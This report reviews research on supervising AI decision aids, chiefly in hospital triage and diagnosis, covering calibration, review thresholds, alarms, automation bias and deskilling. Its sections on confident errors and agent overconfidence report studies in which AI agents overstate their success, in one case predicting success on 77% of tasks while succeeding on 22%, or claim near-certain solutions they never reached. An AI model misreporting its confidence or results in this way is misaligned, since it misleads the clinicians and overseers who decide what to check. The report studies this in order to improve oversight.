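Bansal and colleagues propose measuring an update to a model by its compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they simulated updates to models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Ordinary updates should score higher, because the old versions here were trained on only 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000.

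An update can score highly and still introduce errors that all fall on one group of patients. In the doctor's example, the old version is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 980. Even if the new version's 20 errors are all on patients the old version got right, it scores 930 out of 950, or 98%, and all 20 patients could be elderly. A hospital should therefore ask for a list of the new errors, sorted by subgroup, and tell its nurses about them before the update goes live.

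Developers can also train for compatibility. Normally training minimises a loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues minimise

*L* + λ*D*

where *D* is the same loss counted only over cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A larger λ produces fewer new errors. In their simulations, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility could cost a good deal.

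### Dangers outside the assigned task

Subgroup tests measure how well a system does its assigned task, so they can miss cases where a model does that task well but leaves out something more urgent. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each contained a nodule (a small lump in the lung) and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked to report all significant findings, four language models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

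None of the four models mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. That is less surprising, since they were following the instruction. The result for the work-up request is more worrying because that request didn't forbid mentioning anything and resembles what a busy doctor might type.

Larger or newer models were not reliably better. In a smaller test with 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction in the answers it completed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases. Because models differ this much, a hospital has to test the one it uses, and test it again when the supplier replaces it. The hospital can easily do this by running the same cases with the narrow instruction and with an open one, then counting the findings that appear only with the open one.

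Shin's scenarios were artificial, and other language models judged the answers. A small pilot with real chest X-rays gave results in the same direction, but the judges disagreed too often to give a reliable figure.

Radiologists, too, can miss what they aren't looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the image. A radiologist who is also focused on the nodule therefore can't be relied on to notice what the software left out.

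As a remedy, Shin passed each narrow report, with the original description, to a second model that looked for anything important the first had omitted. It recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, although a model that misses one in ten could easily do the same in a sample that small. On 24 matching cases without a dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts. At that rate, a department would have to read about 125 false alerts for every 1,000 such scans. Without a second check, the radiologist at least needs to know that the software looked only for nodules, so that she does not assume the rest of the scan is clear because the report mentions nothing else.

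## Giving operators confidence signals

A confidence signal gives a separate figure for each output, whereas a warning that the software is right for only 60% of patients on beta blockers gives the same figure for all of them. With a confidence signal, a nurse who has time to recheck the scores of five of her forty patients could pick the five with the lowest confidence. This works only if low-confidence scores are wrong more often than the rest. If she also has to decide how many scores she can safely leave unchecked, the confidence figures themselves must be accurate.

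### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its outputs that prove correct. Checking this requires many outputs, because a single output marked 80% turns out either right or wrong. The usual method sorts outputs into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share that were right.

| Stated confidence | Number of scores | Share right | Gap |
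|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | none |
| 98% | 600 | 90% | 8 points too high |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, ignoring its direction and weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |*conf* − *acc*|

The sum runs over the bins, where *n* is the number of outputs in a bin, *N* is the total number of outputs, *conf* is the bin's average confidence and *acc* is the share of its outputs that were right. Here the sum is (100 × 10 + 300 × 0 + 600 × 8) ÷ 1,000, or 5.8 percentage points.

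The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the hospital put all 1,000 scores into one bin, the ECE would fall to 3.8 points (88.8% average confidence minus 85% accuracy), because the gaps at the two ends would partly cancel. A buyer should therefore ask for the whole table. Checking high confidence figures precisely also takes a lot of data. It takes about 2,000 outputs marked 98% to tell whether they are right 98% of the time or only 97%.

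*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of bins by using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It tested 15 language models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The paper also reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because that model and the one reported as best calibrated had the same Brier score to three decimal places, and the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

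### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A system that is right 90% of the time and marks every output "90% sure" is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help the nurse decide which patients to recheck. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right outputs than to wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right outputs above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right output has higher confidence than every wrong one.

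A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give its estimate for each. The final analysis covered 87 problems.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
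|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The estimates implied about 54 solutions, and the model found nine. Its ECE was 51 points, but its AUROC was 0.71, and the problems it rated at 75% or higher were more than three times as likely to yield a solution as the others. If it had estimated 10% for every problem, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the estimates wouldn't have helped a mathematician choose which problem to try first. Part of the overconfidence probably arose because the list kept only problems with high estimates, which included many that were too high by chance.

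Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If a hospital's records show that outputs marked 98% confident are right 90% of the time, the hospital can relabel them as 90%, and the new label will stay accurate as long as the system and the mix of patients do not change. Relabelling cannot distinguish a right output from a wrong one with the same score. Telling them apart requires more information about the patient or a better way for the system to estimate its own errors.

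### When to review

The nurse also needs to know how low confidence must fall before she checks. Let *R* be the cost of a review, *E* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the probability that the output is right. Assume for now that review is perfect, so that it catches every error and spoils nothing. Reviewing then costs *R* every time. Skipping the review costs nothing if the output is right and *E* if it is wrong, which averages (1 − *c*)*E*. Review is therefore cheaper when *R* < (1 − *c*)*E*, or

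*c* < 1 − *R*/*E*

If a hospital rates the burden of a review at 5 and the harm of an uncaught error at 200 on the same scale, the threshold is 1 − 5/200 = 0.975, and the nurse should review every score with confidence below 97.5%. The threshold falls to 0.75 for a sprained ankle, where the harm of an error might be 20, and rises to 0.999 for chest pain, where it might be 5,000. A department that uses one threshold for all patients will review too many sprained ankles and too few cases of chest pain.

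How well the threshold works depends on how well the confidence scores are calibrated. The 600 scores marked 98% in the hospital's table are just above the threshold of 0.975, so the nurse accepts them without review and expects to lose 0.02 × 200 = 4 per case. But they are right only 90% of the time, so she loses 0.10 × 200 = 20 per case on average, when review would have cost 5. Over 600 patients, that comes to 12,000 instead of 3,000. Confidence that is too low also wastes money, but less. If scores marked 90% were right 99% of the time, she would spend 5 on reviewing each one when skipping the review would have cost 2 on average.

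Real reviewers miss some errors and spoil some correct outputs, which lowers the threshold. The operator in the earlier break-even example catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. If spoiling a correct output is as bad as missing an error, the threshold for her falls to about 0.91. Her review of the mislabelled scores would save only 1.4 per case, compared with 15 for a perfect reviewer.

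A threshold is also little use without discrimination, meaning that the system's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. If a calibrated system assigns 90% confidence to every case, the nurse has to review them all, whereas if it assigns 98% she reviews none.

### Alarms for rare faults

An alarm is a confidence signal with only two levels. The sepsis alarm was false eleven times in twelve because sepsis is rare, and even a much more accurate alarm can have this problem. Suppose that one case in 1,000 contains a fault, and that the alarm goes off for 99% of the faults and for 2% of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases, this gives:

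| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 1,998 |
| No alarm | 1 | 97,902 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, or about 5%, are real. The alarm discriminates very well, and its silence is excellent evidence that nothing is wrong. But an operator who answers every alarm has a 38% chance of answering 20 in a row without finding a fault. If she starts answering only one alarm in five, the department catches about 20 of the 100 faults, even though the alarm's sensitivity is 99%.

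Whether an operator is wrong to ignore an alarm depends on the costs of checking and of missing a fault. If a check costs 5 and a missed fault costs 200, answering is worthwhile, because a 4.7% chance of avoiding a loss of 200 is worth 9.4. If a missed fault cost 100, ignoring the alarm would be cheaper. The operator can hardly make this judgement unless someone has told her how often the alarm is right and what a missed fault costs.

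Making the alarm more sensitive would barely help, because it already misses only one fault in 100. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 1% of fault-free cases raises the share of real alarms to 9%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. A second, independent check might achieve nearly as much. If it passed on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the operator would get 89 real alarms and 100 false ones. Ten more faults would be missed, so the department would have to decide whether her attention to the remaining alarms justified missing them.

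### How people respond to confidence

People readily follow confidence labels, even misleading ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On the eight puzzles where the label was appropriate (high and right, or low and wrong), people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On the seven where it was misleading (high and wrong, or low and right), accuracy rose by only 2 points, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

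Misleading labels increased both kinds of mistake. Compared with fitting labels, they about tripled the study's measure of giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and raised its measure of sticking to a wrong answer despite correct advice more than elevenfold. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), but rated advice with fitting labels only slightly above advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09).

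Fregosi and colleagues describe the two sets of puzzles as calibrated and miscalibrated, but the sets also differ in discrimination. In the first set the label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and in the second it was exactly backwards. A real product would probably fall between these extremes. The sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that a misleading label does harm, but a hospital could not use it to estimate the benefit of reducing its ECE from 6 points to 2.

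*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing calibration alone. Its simulated AI named the city in a photograph and was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Only 26% of the people working with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and showed them whether each practice answer was right. About three quarters then recognised it. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, so overall they did no better.

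People can get better at using an AI's confidence to judge its answers with practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's confidence in each of 50 answers, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
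| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person mentally converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that it is right:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly the person responds to changes in confidence. Both shift after each surprise. At the start, people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, so they treated a stated 50% as about 13%. With reversed confidence, *w* has to become negative, and 44% of the participants in that group never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

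This suggests that operators can get used to a system whose confidence scores are always too high, provided the scores still rise and fall with its accuracy. But the conditions were ideal, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using them perfectly could have reached 97% accuracy. Half of the answers were also wrong, which gave people plenty of errors to learn from. A triage nurse, who encounters few errors and seldom hears about them, is more like the people in the first experiment by Li and colleagues, most of whom did not notice that the confidence scores were miscalibrated.

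### Words and kinds of uncertainty

Chatbots often express doubt in words instead of numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, whose answers came from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot and were right on four of the questions. Half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for some participants, and an impersonal version ("It's not clear, but it seems") for others.

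| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 63.9% |
| Half with impersonal doubt | 67.9% |
| Half with first-person doubt | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

People scored significantly higher when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it gave plain answers, while the gain from impersonal doubt could be due to chance. People without the AI still scored highest, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

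The researchers placed the phrases at random, so "I'm not sure" was as likely to precede a right answer as a wrong one and worked as a general warning. In the first-person group, the phrases raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, randomly placed phrases would help only if the system was wrong on more than about a quarter of questions. With a system that is right 95% of the time, they would lower people's accuracy by about two points. The phrases would have to appear mainly on wrong answers to be useful with such a system.

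Other phrases change reliance without expressing any confidence. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found across nine studies with 450 participants that a polite opening such as "I'm happy to help!" led people to rely on a model's answers 30% more. A supplier who tests only whether the stated confidence figures are calibrated would miss this effect.

Telling people why a system's prediction is uncertain seems to matter less than one might expect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned, for example when its training data included few patients similar to the current one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that the available information cannot explain, as when two patients with identical readings have different outcomes. More training cases can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

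Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested the distinction with people estimating house prices. The AI offered a price range, and the researchers told one group that its width reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge and another that it reflected variation in the data. All 80 participants had passed a test on the idea. They gave the AI's advice less weight as the range widened, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In a second experiment with another 80 people, showing both kinds of uncertainty separately did not significantly change average reliance, although people rejected the advice outright more often when one kind was high.

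These participants could use the distinction only to decide how far to move their estimate. A nurse could also use it to decide what to do next. If the software's data include few patients like this one, she can ask a doctor who has seen many. If similar patients have had different outcomes, a second opinion on the same readings will add little, and she might instead measure the patient's vital signs again in 20 minutes. It is not yet known whether a label would prompt the right choice.

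### How language models produce confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one along with the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also describes other methods. One is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". Another is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 18 of 20 answers agree, confidence is high. Agreement measures consistency, though, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will still look confident.

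A confidence figure that a model states is generated text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often its own answers are right.

Training can make the problem worse. Developers improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the right answers, usually with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) explains that this scheme rewards a lucky guess as much as careful reasoning and gives the model no incentive to express doubt.

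Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with confidence 0.1 earns −0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

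The reward prevents the model from learning to give answers that are certainly wrong and state zero confidence in them, even though this would make it perfectly calibrated. With honest confidence, the average reward is *p*², where *p* is the chance that the answer is right, so the model always gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would get about −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

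The researchers trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on those and on six other sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
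| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the trained task against 0.50 with the usual reward. MIT EECS reports that the method cut calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the result on the trained task. On new tasks it cut the error by a little over half, leaving an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. A review threshold of 0.975 would be meaningless with confidence figures that far off. A hospital would therefore have to measure calibration on its own patients even if the supplier had trained the model this way.

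Damani and colleagues also tried using the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer as a confidence signal. A reasoning model has usually committed to its answer in the preceding text, so this probability is nearly always high. The ECE was 36 points. But the AUROC was 0.72, the best of any method they tried on that task, so these inflated probabilities could still have helped someone choose which answers to check first.

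### Confident errors and long tasks

Even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident errors. Of 10,000 outputs that it marks 98%, 200 are wrong, and a nurse who reviews only outputs below 97.5% will see none of them. Some errors will be missed unless the nurse checks everything, and the threshold takes this into account. The danger is greater when high-confidence outputs are wrong more often than their scores imply.

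In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis M. Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. When it stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time, although it was right only 88.9% of the time when irrelevant documents were mixed in.

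When the six models had to search among irrelevant documents, 72% of their wrong answers carried a confidence of 80% or more. However, the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading the share fell to about half, so the models were probably less overconfident than they first appeared. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, so a second company's model is not an independent check.

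Accuracy also fell as questions required more linked steps. With irrelevant documents present, the models were right at least 91% of the time when a question needed two linked look-ups, but between 38% and 71% of the time when it needed five. A decline of this kind is expected because each step adds another chance of error. If an AI agent carries out 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole run has only a 67% chance of containing no error, so a confidence figure for the last step is a poor guide to the accuracy of the run.

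Agents estimate their overall success poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted success on 77% of tasks but succeeded on only 22%. Estimates made before the work started tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the differences were not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Finished work can look convincing even when an essential part is missing. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model estimated a 90% chance of solving one problem, but it only reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

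More information may help agents judge their own work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their scores on average, but less so when they had more information about the task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), by researchers at the software company Salesforce, describes another approach, a simple model that estimates confidence using measurements from every stage of an agent's work. It improved both calibration and discrimination on eight sets of test tasks. An operator still needs to know which steps to check, because a warning that a 50-step job has a 40% chance of failure doesn't show where the problem might be.

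## Organising the work of monitoring and keeping skills

An operator who learns that a 50-step job has probably failed still has to find the fault and fix it. She can do this only if she has been monitoring the job, knows roughly what state it is in and could still do the work herself. Industrial plants had trouble meeting all three conditions decades before there were AI agents to supervise.

### The ironies of automation

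*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers saw operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could, leaving people the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators also had to watch for rare failures of the automatic control and take over when one occurred.

Long periods of monitoring erode the skills an operator needs to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots first one way and then the other. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they have to be better than average when they are out of practice.

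An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had those skills. A hospital will be in the same position when it hires triage nurses who have never worked without the software.

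A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than she can, she cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this task impossible. That seems right where the operator sees only the readings that the machine sees, but it is too strong for triage, where the nurse can also see the patient.

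In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later caused accidents.

### Attention and the time needed to take over

Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people do not closely monitor equipment that has worked well for years. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Nurses who are required to initial every score may likewise do so without checking it.

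The half-hour figure applies to people watching quiet screens, but a triage desk is usually busy. The nurse stops checking scores because she has thirty patients to attend to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend breaks and rotation between tasks for people who oversee AI agents. These should help someone who watches a quiet screen for hours, but they would help the nurse less, because she needs fewer other jobs.

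Even a skilled and attentive operator needs time to take over. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, so that they had some idea of what it would do next and how they would need to respond. Someone who takes over from automation without warning has no such preparation. If the triage software crashes, the nurse becomes responsible for thirty patients she did not sort herself. She can assess any one of them, but she does not know who has been getting worse.

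What a person can contribute therefore depends on how quickly a failure does harm. Bainbridge's advice comes to roughly this:

| Situation | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The system shuts itself down |
| Harm follows within seconds | A reliable automatic response; if none is possible and failure would cost too much, nobody should build the system |
| There is time to act but not to think | An operator who has rehearsed the response often on a realistic simulator, with automation doing whatever she has no time for |
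| The process can wait several minutes | An operator who works out what is happening and then acts |

A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer travels about 150 metres in that time. A carmaker cannot really rely on her as a safeguard against a failure that she must correct within two seconds.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because they can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until nobody can bring the process back under control.

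### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a work rule that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own judgement first. Recording it first should prevent anchoring, because people have not yet seen the figure they might anchor on.

The best-known evidence that controlling when people see AI advice can reduce over-trust comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI help with decisions about food. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions under these rules than when the suggestion simply appeared with an explanation. They also liked the most effective versions least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

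Schlicker and colleagues set a harder test, in which physicians judged 40 heart sound recordings while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Half of the 48 physicians saw the AI's answer ("normal" or "abnormal") before listening. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could replay the recording and change their answer. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with another recording's picture, as a further clue that something was wrong.

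The AI was wrong in all of the last ten recordings, and there were only two possible answers, so a physician could be right only by overruling it. The physicians' 58% accuracy on those recordings is therefore also the rate at which they detected the AI's errors.

| | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was always wrong | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Reported a decline without prompting | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
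| Reported a decline when asked | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

In the last ten recordings, the physicians who judged first did 12.5 points worse, although the researchers had predicted that judging first would help. With 24 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size. A rough 95% range for the effect of judging first runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

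These physicians gave up some good answers. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Even in the block where the AI was never right, trust dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

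Deferring to an AI can be sensible. Suppose a nurse and an AI each decide whether a patient is urgent. She is right 85% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 18.5% of patients, and the AI is right in 77% of those disagreements. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 50%, they disagree about half of the patients, and she is right in 85% of the disagreements. She cannot tell from one disagreement whether the AI has become less accurate, but a hospital that records both answers will see the disagreement rate rise from about one patient in five to one in two. Asking the nurse to judge each patient before she sees the AI's answer produces that record, whether or not it makes her more accurate.

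Other studies found different effects of order. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI reports that this was true even of physicians, especially when they saw a written explanation first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall difference between the two orders. Its 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when it gave its analysis first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone, but the trial had the power to detect only a gap of about 10 points. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

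The findings conflict partly because deferring more to an AI does not always make people less accurate. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the trial by Everett and colleagues, so a clinician who deferred to it more would usually score higher. In the dermatology study, the order changed how far people deferred, but wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy. This does not explain the heart-sound results, because deferring to an AI that is always wrong can only do harm.

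The form of the advice may matter. A paragraph of reasons can shape how a doctor looks at a skin lesion, whereas the heart-sound AI gave a single word. Committing to an answer first may also make each disagreement more unsettling, because a physician who has just chosen "normal" and then reads "abnormal" has a new reason to doubt what she heard. Both explanations are guesses, and the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

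Anyone who adopts the rule should also keep the two judgements independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system before it gave its own analysis. Across the 58 cases the researchers compared, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. The clinicians' answers had evidently influenced the supposedly independent second opinion. A hospital should give the system only the facts of the case until the system has answered.

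On this evidence, a manager has good reasons to ask for a first judgement, but should not count on it to catch a malfunction.

### Courses and on-screen prompts

Bad advice from AI can still mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

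If the flawed advice did no harm in the three sound cases, the whole loss came from the other three, where about 62% of leading diagnoses must have been right. In that case, physicians resisted the wrong advice or did not consult it most of the time. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done worse without the course.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information ordinarily causes such a drop. Their objection is fair, because the researchers had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, and so could not show that physicians followed the wrong advice because it came from a machine. Goulas and colleagues made that comparison with teachers and found that the AI label accounted for only a small part of the error.

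The objection affects what a hospital should teach, even though the patient gets the wrong treatment either way. If physicians are vulnerable to any plausible error, teaching them about the quirks of language models will help less than teaching them to check claims against the patient's file, whatever their source.

In a second trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was an average across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval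 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information about the case, in the form of a confidence signal from three other models. The gain may therefore have come from better information rather than closer attention. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the overall accuracy figure. The light probably accounted for most of the gain, since Behzad and colleagues found that stating an AI's overall accuracy made no significant difference. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than the errors language models make by themselves, which different models often share.

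### Losing skills and keeping them

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the video as they search. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors whose clinics had begun to use such a system routinely. Across 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

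Sánchez treats this as a signal, not proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes. For instance, the patients doctors examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier patients.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted the colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

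| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the doctors seem to have neither learned from the AI nor lost skill from using it.

The result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range for the last phase extends down to a rate of about 23%. Most doctors used the AI for only about 100 colonoscopies, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after losing it. The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. An earlier trial that Sánchez reviews found that much of the AI's benefit was in adenomas of 5 mm or less, so doctors might stop noticing the smallest growths without the Norwegian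 figures changing.

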